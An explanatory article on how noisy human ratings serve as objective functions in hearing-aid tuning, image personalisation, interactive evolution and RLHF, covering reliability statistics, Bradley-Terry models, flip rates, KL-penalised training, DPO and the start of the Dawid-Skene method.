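# Noisy human ratings as objective functions in optimisation and learning

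## How a human rating becomes an objective function

An objective function is the quantity that an optimisation or training procedure is designed to maximise or minimise. Engineers can often compute it directly, as with the drag on a wing or the share of test cases that a program passes. But no instrument measures how natural a voice sounds through a hearing aid or how helpful a chatbot's answer is, so people have to rate them. Here, a rating means any human judgement used as data, such as a score on a scale, a choice between two items, or a yes or no. Ratings are noisy because two people often disagree about the same item, and one person may answer differently an hour later. These errors enter any procedure that optimises ratings, and researchers in psychometrics, statistics and machine learning disagree about how much harm they do and how to deal with them.

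### Three loops with a person in them

Clinicians usually set a hearing aid from the user's audiogram and a formula for the average ear, which suits some users badly. In *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound*, Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues (2021) describe an app, made by the manufacturer they work for, that lets users do the last stage of tuning by ear. The app plays two settings, and the user marks which sounds better and by how much. Three frequency channels with 13 steps each give 2,197 settings. Comparing every pair would take more than 2.4 million judgements, but the app asks for at most 24. After each answer it refits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates how much the user would like each setting, including those not yet heard, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then plays the pair with the largest expected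 improvement. In an early test, eight of ten participants ended with a setting that they significantly preferred to the baseline in blind comparisons. The process never converged for the other two, and Balling and colleagues attribute this to unsystematic preferences. They add that even consistent users give noisy answers, because preferences and the sound of the room change.

In *Efficient Personalization of Amplification in Hearing Aids via Multi-band Bayesian Machine Learning*, Ni, Lobarinas and Kehtarnavaz (2024) took eight listeners with hearing loss through 28 comparisons in under ten minutes. They kept the number of comparisons low by treating five frequency bands as independent; otherwise the search would have covered 32,768 settings. Afterwards, the listeners chose their personal setting over the standard one about six times as often as the reverse.

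The same kind of loop steers image generators. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses 631 people's recorded choices between pairs of images for the same prompt to estimate how much weight each person puts on 50 visual dimensions. The system then searches for images that score well on a given person's weights. *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) involves the user throughout the search. A user with a particular picture in mind sees four candidates, picks the closest, and gets four new ones, for 50 rounds.

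Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the idea to language models. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) describes the standard version. A pretrained model writes two answers to a prompt, and a human evaluator picks the better one. The developers use a large set of these choices to fit a second network, the reward model, which predicts how well people would rate a new answer. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then shifts the first model towards answers with a high predicted rating. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs.

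When human ratings serve as an objective function, an algorithm proposes candidates (the things people rate, such as gain settings, images or answers), a person rates them, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what people like and proposes again. Interactive evolution, in which a person picks the designs that breed the next generation, follows the same steps. The true objective is the quality that the user or designer wants to improve, but the algorithm never observes it. It optimises a proxy instead, either the ratings or a prediction of them. How long the person stays in the loop affects whether mistaken ratings can be corrected. A hearing-aid user who taps the wrong button can correct the mistake at the next comparison. In the standard form of RLHF, the annotators finish rating, and a reward model trained on their ratings, including the mistaken ones, replaces them for the rest of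 training.

The format of the question varies as well. Rajagopalan, Wei and Roy Choudhury (2025), in *Sample-Constrained Black Box Optimization for Audio Personalization*, asked listeners to score sound filters from 0 to 10, with a budget of 30 questions. Chatbots often offer a thumbs up or down. RLHF usually asks people to compare answers, but designers still have to choose a scale, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. One public leaderboard uses a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's annotators for early versions of Claude used an eight-point scale with no tie, so they had to favour one answer. Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won.

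### What a rating contains

Suppose that rater $r$ gives candidate $i$ the score $y_{ir}$. A useful way to take that score apart is

$$y_{ir} = q_i + b_i + s_r + t_{ir} + e_{ir}$$

The first term, $q_i$, is the candidate's quality on the true objective. The second, $b_i$, is shared bias, an error that most raters make in the same direction about this candidate, for instance because the answer is long and looks thorough. The third, $s_r$, is the rater's severity, which shifts all of their scores by the same amount. The fourth, $t_{ir}$, is the rater's particular taste for this candidate, which would reappear if they rated it again next week. The last, $e_{ir}$, is random error, such as a lapse of attention or a mistyped score. It varies between raters and occasions and averages to zero.

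Simpler versions of the model are common. In The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, a score is the sum of a baseline, a value for the item, a bias for the labeller and noise. Bias that labellers share is therefore counted as part of the item's value, and individual taste is counted as noise. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), from the statistics of exam marking, separates a marker's average severity from their severity towards each candidate, and uses the spread of the candidate-specific severities to measure the marker's consistency.

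Differences in taste between people can be large enough to measure. When Bai and colleagues replaced each person's own weights with one set for everybody, accuracy at predicting choices between unseen images fell by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points, from about 77%. Whether taste counts as an error depends on the purpose. The target for a hearing aid is its one wearer's taste, whereas developers of a chatbot that gives millions of people the same answers usually want the average and treat departures from it as noise.

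Most projects lack the data to separate two pairs of terms in the equation. Taste can be distinguished from random error only if the same person rates the same candidate at least twice. Separating quality ($q_i$) from shared bias ($b_i$) requires an outside measure of quality. More ratings don't help, because both terms depend only on the candidate and affect every rater's score in the same way.

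Comparisons get rid of one term. If a rater judges A against B, the relevant quantity is the difference between the two scores, and $s_r$ cancels:

$$y_{Ar} - y_{Br} = (q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B) + (t_{Ar} - t_{Br}) + (e_{Ar} - e_{Br})$$

A bias that raters share still distorts a comparison unless it affects both candidates equally. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both by comparing them and by scoring them from 1 to 5. On a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, comparisons reached 0.795 and scores reached 0.697. Severity cannot explain that gap, since a uniformly harsh expert ranks the paintings in the same order as a lenient one. Ties on the five-point scale and standards that drift from one painting to the next are likelier causes. However, comparisons yield only an order in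 arbitrary units, so they don't show whether the winner was any good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the comparisons to set the order and the scores that experts agreed on to set the scale.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between candidates. Writing $V$ for the variance of each term, and taking the terms as independent, an analyst who has nothing but ratings can estimate

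$$\rho = \frac{V_q + V_b}{V_q + V_b + V_s + V_t + V_e}$$

Bias that all raters share counts as signal because it is in the numerator of the reliability ratio. If every rater scores every candidate and only the ranking matters, the variance in rater severity, $V_s$, drops out of the denominator. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives a worked example with simulated raters who mark short texts from 0 to 5. The variance is 0.871 between texts, 0.145 in severity, and 0.391 for taste and random error together, which the design cannot separate. One rater then has a reliability of 0.69 for ranking the texts and 0.62 for judging their absolute level, where severity matters.

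Averaging raises reliability at a predictable rate. Add up the scores of $k$ raters, and the part they have in common grows in proportion to $k$, so its variance grows with $k^2$. Independent errors partly cancel, and their variance grows only with $k$. The ratio of the two gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

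Averaging ratings raises a single-rater reliability of 0.4 to about 0.73 with four raters and 0.87 with ten. Kishore's 0.69 rises to 0.87 with three. The first few raters provide most of the gain, so projects seldom buy more than a handful of ratings per item.

As $k$ grows, the formula approaches 1 however large the shared bias is. The correlation between the averaged rating and the true objective approaches a lower ceiling, which is $\sqrt{V_q/(V_q+V_b)}$ if bias and quality are unrelated. When the bias variance is a quarter of the quality variance, this ceiling is 0.89. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into a set of simulated machine raters. Their reliability and their agreement with human raters were both high, and only a separate regression on length revealed the bias. In an example from The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, human labellers who checked advertisements for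 policy violations with an old set of tools were more consistent with one another than the company's experts were. A group with new tools was less consistent, but its pooled labels were much closer to the experts' verdicts.

### Agreement and the flip rate

For choices and categories, the simplest statistic is percent agreement: how often two raters give the same answer. It flatters raters when one answer is common. Two people who each roll a die, and answer "yes" only on a six, agree 72% of the time without looking at anything. Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each rater uses each category,

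$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Two datasets with the same raw agreement can have different kappas, because lopsided answers make chance agreement more likely. In an example from the data-labelling company Scale AI, two reviewers agree on 70% of 50 papers, and kappa is 0.405. If ten of the papers that both accepted are changed to papers that both rejected, agreement is still 70%, but kappa falls to 0.219.

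Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings and to numerical scales:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same candidate, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole set. For categories, disagreement is 0 or 1. For scores, it is usually the squared difference, so the disagreement between a 2 and a 5 is nine times that between a 2 and a 3.

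What does a given level of agreement imply about errors? *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators who judged answers to general instructions. Take balanced pairs, where each position holds the winner half the time. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46. Now suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each rater, independently of the other, names the wrong winner with probability ε, the flip rate. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

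$$p_o = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$$

Setting this to 0.73 and solving gives ε ≈ 0.16. (On balanced pairs κ equals $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, so κ and the flip rate contain the same information.) This flip rate falls within the 5% to 20% range that the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for most real annotation.

The 16% figure assumes that every pair has the same error rate, which makes it the lowest average that independent errors allow. Errors surely cluster where two answers are close in quality, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates annotators that way. In the extreme case, raters never err on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They still agree 73% of the time, but the average error rate is 27%. Shared bias raises the true figure further, because raters who make the same mistake agree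 with each other. Differences in taste lower it, because when two people simply want different things, neither has named a wrong winner. The 16% therefore depends on these assumptions, and a dataset's real share of wrong labels may be far from it.

### From choices to scores

An optimiser needs a number to climb, and comparisons supply only winners. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way across in 1927. Each candidate has a fixed value, each act of judgement adds Gaussian noise to it, and the rater picks whichever candidate comes out higher at that moment. The chance that A beats B is then

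$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\tau}\right)$$

where $r$ is a candidate's score, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal curve. Ni and colleagues use this formula in their hearing-aid work. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a close relative in 1952, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

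Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The two curves are so alike that the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. In both, the noise is useful because the frequency of upsets is the only evidence of how far apart two candidates are. If A beat B every time, the data would fit any large gap equally well.

The built-in errors of the Bradley-Terry model fade as the gap widens. Real annotators also misclick and misread on easy pairs, and a constant flip rate captures that. If $p$ is the chance that A would win in an error-free record, the chance that the record shows A as the winner is

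$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,p$$

*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) uses this form to estimate ε from data, and notes that the estimate works only when ε is below one half. At one half, $p$ drops out of the expression and the labels carry no information. Above one half, the same data would fit equally well with every score reversed.

Fitting a reward model means finding scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible, the method of maximum likelihood. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, developers adjust the parameters $\phi$ of the reward network $r_\phi$ so as to minimise

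$$L(\phi) = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)$$

Each pair raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a weight equal to the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite outcome. If the model ranks a pair correctly with 95% confidence, the weight is 0.05, but it rises to 0.95 if the label on that pair is flipped. Flipped labels on easy pairs therefore affect the scores more than any other labels, at least until the model has enough correct examples to outweigh them.

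The fitted score estimates $q + b$, the sum of quality and shared bias, averaged over the raters, because their choices contain no information that would separate the two. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things that a single reward score has to summarise, along with the annotators' culture and the layout of the screen they worked on.

### From scores to a trained model

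With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest possible score. Developers hold back from that, because the reward model has seen ratings only for outputs like those of the starting model and can be badly wrong elsewhere. The standard RLHF objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big) \Big]$$

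The objective is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average reward of its answers over the range of prompts $x$, minus β times its distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The distance is the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the new policy's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start contributes a term of about 2.3 to that average each time it comes up. A large β keeps the policy close to $\pi_0$, while a β of zero lets it move any distance from $\pi_0$ to increase the reward.

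The objective has an exact solution, which shows what happens to errors:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The reward stands in the exponent. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model scores one answer 0.5 too high. Compared with an equally good answer that has an accurate score, the optimal policy gives it $e^5$, or nearly 150 times, the probability that it should have.

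Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a loss that contains nothing but the policy and its starting point:

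$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Training lowers this loss by making the chosen answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start. The human labels now shape the policy directly, so a flipped label trains it towards the worse answer, and there is no separate reward model in which a developer might catch the mistake.

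Researchers hold five main views of the noise in ratings, which differ mainly in which term of the measurement model they consider largest. The oldest is that most of the noise is random error, which averages out over enough ratings or rounds of search. The second is that raters and labels err in regular ways, so a good statistical model can estimate and correct the errors. The third, held by those who study overoptimisation, is that the problem comes from the optimiser, which selects candidates whose scores are too high. The fourth is that shared bias is the main problem, because averaging does not remove errors that lean in one direction. The fifth is that part of the supposed noise is real differences in taste between people, which averaging would erase.

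## The view that random noise averages out

Suppose a rater's mistakes favour a candidate as often as they count against it. An optimiser that relies on such ratings will take some wrong steps, but those steps have no common direction and largely cancel, while the steps towards better candidates add up. Noise then makes the search slower and more expensive but does no other harm. Artists and engineers have run evolutionary searches with human judges since the 1980s, so this view had practical support long before anyone trained a chatbot.

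### Evolution with a human judge

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates and scores each one with a fitness function. It breeds the next generation from the high scorers, mixing their parameters and changing a few at random. In interactive evolution, a person gives the scores instead. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, traces the method to the biologist Richard Dawkins's 1986 biomorphs. His program drew branching figures from a few genes that set the number and angles of the branches. He picked a figure, the program drew mutated versions of it, and many rounds of this produced shapes that looked like insects.

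Takagi (2001) surveyed about 250 papers, on uses ranging from computer graphics and jazz melodies to hearing aids. In one experiment with a known right answer, three professional tasters at a Berlin coffee roaster guided a search for the proportions of five coffees that would match a target blend (described in Takagi 2002, a Japanese version of the survey). By the eleventh generation the search had found a mixture indistinguishable from the target. In another experiment, users tuned a filter by ear to repair distorted speech. Other listeners also heard an improvement, so the search had picked up more than the passing errors of a single user.

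Takagi, Ohya and Ohsaki (1996), in *Improvement of Input Interface for Interactive Genetic Algorithms and its Evaluation*, measured how much a person's scores fluctuate. They took 20 cartoon faces from each of three stages of a search and had one volunteer score all of them five times, in shuffled order. They estimated the typical error from the spread of the five scores for each face. They then simulated searches in which every score carried a random error of about that size, and the searches still closed in on their target. From this line of work, Takagi concludes that fluctuations in users' scores have little effect on the outcome.

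The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. One volunteer supplied all the measurements, and the simulated errors were symmetrical by design, so the simulation could not have revealed harm from errors biased in one direction. The simulation is still good evidence that ordinary inconsistency is tolerable. Takagi also gives a reason to expect this, since a person's optimum is an area rather than a point. Someone looking for next year's car design would be happy with many designs, and any two that the person can't tell apart are equally good, so an error that moves the search from one acceptable design to another does no harm.

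Takagi saw fatigue as the main constraint, because a person tires after 10 or 20 generations, while a computer can run thousands. The population also has to be small, since a screen fits only so many images and a listener can remember only a few sounds. In *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution*, Takagi and Pallez (2009) put the practical limit at 10 to 20 candidates per generation, which allows at most 400 ratings over 20 generations.

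That limit can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Takagi and Pallez used a simulated user to compare four search methods with 16 candidates per generation. Their preferred method clearly outperformed the others after about ten generations on the simplest task, but took about 40 on the harder ones, and a real user would have given up by then. Fatigue probably also increases the noise, as Takagi and colleagues expected users' standards to become less precise over the generations.

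### Coarse scales

Deciding whether a sound deserves 62 or 63 points out of 100 is tiring and mostly pointless, so designers of these systems often offer five or seven levels instead. The coarse scale adds its own error, which Nakano and Takagi (2009), in *Influence of Fitness Quantization Noise on the Performance of Interactive PSO*, call quantisation noise. It is the difference between a candidate's actual value and the level the user assigns to it.

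If the levels are $w$ points apart and the underlying scores are spread evenly between them, rounding adds an error with variance $w^2/12$. Five levels on a 100-point range are 20 points apart, so the standard deviation of the rounding error is about 5.8 points. Variances add, so for a rater whose scores already vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, rounding raises the total standard deviation only to about 11.5 points.

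Random variation in a rater's impressions even helps here, because it turns a fixed rounding error into one that averages out. If a candidate is worth 3.4 on a five-point scale, a perfectly steady rater gives it a 3 every time, and averaging repeated ratings never recovers the missing 0.4. If the rater's impression varies with a standard deviation of half a point, they sometimes give a 4 and occasionally a 2, and the average over many ratings is about 3.4.

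Takagi and colleagues compared a continuous scale with scales of 3 to 15 levels in simulation. Over the first 20 generations they saw little difference, whether or not the simulated rater fluctuated. They also report correlations of at least 0.99 between the continuous and coarse scales, but this is weak support, because two searches that both improve steadily will correlate even if one stays behind. Coarse scales did significantly worse only after tens or hundreds of generations, according to Takagi, and no human judge lasts that long. Eighteen volunteers who scored faces shown one at a time found five levels significantly easier to use than 196.

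Some algorithms tolerate noise less well. Nakano and Takagi compared a genetic algorithm, the most common kind of evolutionary search, with particle swarm optimisation, in which every candidate moves partly towards the best point the group has found so far. On one standard test function, where lower is better, both methods reached 0.01 or below within 20 generations with exact scores. With a simulated user who gave relative scores on five levels, the genetic algorithm reached 1.47 and the swarm only 18.4. Increasing the number of levels from 5 to 1,000 hardly changed the genetic algorithm's progress but improved the swarm's.

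This is partly because several candidates tie for best on a coarse scale, and the swarm may follow the wrong one. Nakano and Takagi had some success on simple, single-peaked functions by steering towards the average position of the tied candidates. The genetic algorithm was already safer because it breeds from many parents, so no single score determines where the search goes.

### More candidates or more ratings of each

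The obvious remedy for noise is to rate each candidate several times and average the ratings. Jin and Branke (2005), in *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments*, call this explicit averaging. They contrast it with implicit averaging, which happens in any large population because similar candidates recur, and a lucky score for one is likely to offset an unlucky score for another.

Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, worked out when the implicit kind is the better buy. A genetic algorithm makes progress by finding out which features good candidates have in common. What it needs to estimate is therefore the average quality of all candidates with a given feature, say a warm colour scheme. Suppose that $r$ such candidates get $n$ ratings each. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance in true quality among candidates with the feature, and $\tau^2$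 the variance of the random error in one rating. The estimated average then has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{r} + \frac{\tau^2}{rn}$$

The first term comes from which candidates happened to be sampled, and the second from rating error. The second depends only on $rn$, the total number of ratings. If the budget fixes that total, rating each candidate more times leaves the second term unchanged and makes the first larger, because fewer candidates can be rated.

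Suppose the budget is 100 ratings, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\tau^2 = 4$, so that a single rating contains four times as much noise variance as real variance. Rating ten candidates ten times each gives a variance of $1/10 + 4/100 = 0.14$. Rating a hundred candidates once each looks less careful, but it gives a variance of $1/100 + 4/100 = 0.05$, about a third as much.

This comparison treats new candidates as free. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette's cost model has two parts, a fixed overhead for each candidate, written α, and a cost β for each sample of its quality. Minimising the variance for a fixed total cost gives the best number of ratings per candidate:

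$$n^* = \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{\beta}}$$

If α is close to zero, one rating per candidate is best. If a new candidate costs four times as much as a rating, the example above gives $n^* = 4$. With a budget worth 100 ratings, one rating each allows 20 candidates and gives a variance of 0.25, while four ratings each allow 12.5 candidates on average and give a variance of 0.16. Several ratings make sense for a prototype chair, because building it is expensive. A language model's answer costs almost nothing to generate, so α is close to zero. The time spent reading the answer counts towards β, because every new rater has to read it.

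Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette's test case was the alignment of digital images, where the noise came from checking only a random sample of the pixels. Random sampling guarantees that these errors average to zero, but a human rater's errors may not.

Later results partly support them. Larkin and Ryan (2009), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of noisy fitness functions with genetic algorithms*, found that with more than 10% noise and the same total number of evaluations, a genetic algorithm with a modest population that evaluated each candidate once beat one that evaluated candidates repeatedly. They also describe a "Glass Ceiling", at which the algorithm confuses very good candidates with perfect ones. A limit of this kind is to be expected, because the differences between candidates shrink near the optimum while the noise stays the same.

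Jin and Branke, however, found conflicting results in the literature. For one kind of evolution strategy on a simple bowl-shaped function, repeated ratings worked better than a larger population in both theory and experiments. A larger population worked better for strategies that average several parents to make each offspring, provided that the ratio of parents to offspring was right. The conflict makes sense if a larger population helps only an algorithm that pools information across its members. Jin and Branke also cite a few studies in which moderate noise improved the search by helping it escape local optima, the points from which every small change looks worse.

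### The same argument for learning

Policy training involves a similar kind of pooling. In REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, the policy produces an answer $y$, a rater scores it, and the algorithm changes the parameters $\theta$ so as to make $y$ more likely, in proportion to the score. If the score is the true reward $r(y)$ plus an error $\eta$, the estimated direction of improvement is

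$$\hat g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\,\big(r(y) + \eta\big)$$

When the rating error $\eta$ has zero mean and does not depend on the answer $y$, its average contribution to the update is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)] \cdot \mathbb{E}[\eta] = 0$. The expected update is therefore the same as with perfect ratings, and the noise only increases the variance.

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove a version of this for policies that act over many steps. Their subject is agents that practise inside a learned simulation of their environment, but the result on noisy rewards applies more widely. Let each of $K$ trial runs have $H$ steps, with independent errors of variance $\sigma_\eta^2$ in the reward at each step. Then

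$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g] \;\le\; \mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}} + \frac{\sigma_\eta^2\, H\, W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $W^2$ is the average, over runs, of the largest squared gradient of the policy's log-probability in a run. The noise adds only the last term, and doubling the number of runs halves it.

Comparisons need a separate calculation, because a label is either right or wrong. If A would win a share $p$ of error-free comparisons with B, then at flip rate ε the recorded share, $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$, differs from an even split by

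$$(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Symmetric flips multiply the signal by $1-2\varepsilon$, so they cannot change its sign while ε is below one half. The sampling error of a recorded share falls with the square root of the number of labels, so restoring the original precision takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels. If A truly wins 60% of the time, about 100 perfect labels put that share two standard errors from a tie. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the recorded share is 55%, and the same confidence takes about 400 labels.

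| Flip rate ε | Signal that remains | Labels needed, relative to perfect ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 16% | 68% | 2.2 times |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times |
| 45% | 10% | 100 times |

Annotators' 73% agreement implies, under the simplest assumptions, a flip rate ε of 16%. At that rate, a developer would need to buy roughly twice as many labels, which is inconvenient but affordable. The cost becomes very large only as ε approaches one half. This multiplier applies to close pairs, where even perfect labels would be split. On a pair with an obvious winner, one perfect label is enough, whereas with 25% flips it takes a majority of nine labels to be right 95% of the time.

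Flips also compress the scores that a reward model learns. With ε at 25%, small gaps in Bradley-Terry score come out at about half their true size. In the standard RLHF objective, halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the trained policy moves in the same direction but less far. Large gaps shrink by a larger factor because the better candidate's recorded share of wins cannot exceed 75%. A true gap of 2 shrinks to about 0.80, and a true gap of 4 to about 1.05. The better candidate in each pair still scores higher, but very good candidates no longer score much higher than good ones.

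Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) allowed for random responses in an early paper on training from comparisons, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari players using people's choices between short video clips. They built into their preference model a 10% chance that the person responds at random, reasoning that people make some mistakes however large the difference between two clips is. Half of random responses are right by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

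### When the cheapest labels pay

If noise only adds variance, the quality of labels becomes a matter of price. Timor and colleagues let $c$ be the amount spent on annotation for each trial run and $\sigma_\eta^2(c)$ the noise variance which that amount buys. A budget $B$ then pays for $B/c$ runs, and the bound on the extra variance is proportional to

$$\Phi(c) = c\,\sigma_\eta^2(c)$$

The best price is the one with the lowest $\Phi$. An expert who charges twice as much as a crowdworker and has a quarter of the noise variance halves $\Phi$, so the expert is worth hiring. If the expert charges ten times as much for half the variance, $\Phi$ is five times higher, so the money is better spent on more runs with crude labels.

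More generally, if the variance falls as $c^{-p}$, the best labels are the right choice when $p$ is above 1, and the cheapest when it is below 1. If the noise has a floor that no amount of money can lower, the cheapest labels are again the right choice. If the variance falls linearly and reaches zero at some finite price, the cheapest and most expensive labels both do well, and mid-priced labels are the worst choice.

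Averaging several independent raters leaves $\Phi$ unchanged; for example, three raters cost three times as much as one and leave a third of the noise variance. More runs also reduce the part of the variance that does not come from rating noise, so one rating on each of three runs is better than three ratings on one run, as long as the runs themselves cost little. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette reached the same conclusion in another setting. Timor and colleagues minimise an upper bound on the variance and illustrate the rule with hypothetical price curves, so a developer would still have to measure how noise falls with price for real annotators.

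### What the argument assumes

The errors must average to zero, or at least to the same value for every candidate. A harsh rater who takes a point off every answer leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, because a constant cannot make one answer more attractive than another. An error that depends on the answer does change it. Timor and colleagues add a bias to the reward and find that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate becomes

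$$\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{Var}\big[\tilde g^{(1)}\big] + \big\lVert \nabla_\theta B \big\rVert^2$$

where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the estimate from a single run and $B$ is the expected total of the bias over a run. Only the first term contains $K$. If the variance is 100 and the bias term is 1, going from 100 runs to 10,000 cuts the total from 2 to 1.01, and no further spending will get it below 1. Even honest slips can have a non-zero mean on a bounded scale. An answer that deserves five points out of five can only be marked too low.

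Independence matters just as much. If the errors of any two ratings have correlation $c$, the error variance of an average of $n$ ratings is

$$\tau^2\left(\frac{1-c}{n} + c\right)$$

With $\tau^2 = 4$ and 100 independent ratings, the variance of the mean is 0.04. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to 0.44, and no number of additional ratings can bring it below 0.4. Correlations of this size arise easily when one tired person rates a whole batch, or when all the annotators follow the same unclear instruction.

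A reward model breaks the independence of errors less obviously. In REINFORCE with a live rater, the same answer gets a fresh error each time it comes up. A reward model learns from a finite set of labels, and any errors that remain after fitting become a fixed part of its score for that answer. Jin and Branke point out that the error of any learned substitute for a fitness function is fixed once the model exists, so evaluating the same candidate again does not reduce it. Random mistakes by annotators can therefore end up in the bias term. More labels at the fitting stage would reduce their effect, but more training against the finished model would not.

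The argument also fails when someone selects a single candidate by its noisy score. In the earlier example, spreading 100 ratings over 100 candidates gave the better estimate of the group, but each candidate's score had a reliability of only 0.2, compared with 0.71 for ten ratings each. An algorithm that breeds from the top 20 averages over their errors, but a designer who releases only the top scorer has probably picked one whose error raised its score by an unusual amount, an effect that decision analysts call the optimiser's curse.

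## The view that errors can be corrected by modelling each rater

An average gives every rater the same weight, even though a careful rater's votes contain more information than those of someone who clicks through the batch. According to the second view, raters' errors follow patterns, such as frequent guessing, harshness or never using the ends of the scale, that a statistician can estimate from the ratings themselves. A model of these patterns can then discount or undo them, and so recover more information than an average would. The methods come mostly from medicine and exam marking, where several experts often judge the same case and nobody knows the right answer.

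### The Dawid-Skene method

The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene's 1979 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. In their example, five anaesthetists rated 45 patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

The model assumes that each candidate has one true label, which nobody sees. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label that the rater can give. Let $c^{(r)}_{tk}$ be the probability that rater $r$ gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$, and let $p_t$ be the share of candidates whose true label is $t$. With the true labels in hand, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting. With the matrices in hand, Bayes' rule would give the probable labels. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated between the two:

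1. Give each candidate provisional probabilities for its true label, usually the shares of the vote.
2. Fill in every rater's matrix by counting, with each candidate split between the possible true labels according to those probabilities. Set $p_t$ to the average probability of label $t$.
3. Use the new matrices to recalculate the probabilities for each candidate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

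If rater $r$ gave candidate $i$ the label $y_{ir}$, the calculation in step 3 is

$$P(t \mid \text{ratings of } i) = \frac{p_t \prod_r c^{(r)}_{t,\,y_{ir}}}{\sum_u p_u \prod_r c^{(r)}_{u,\,y_{ir}}}$$

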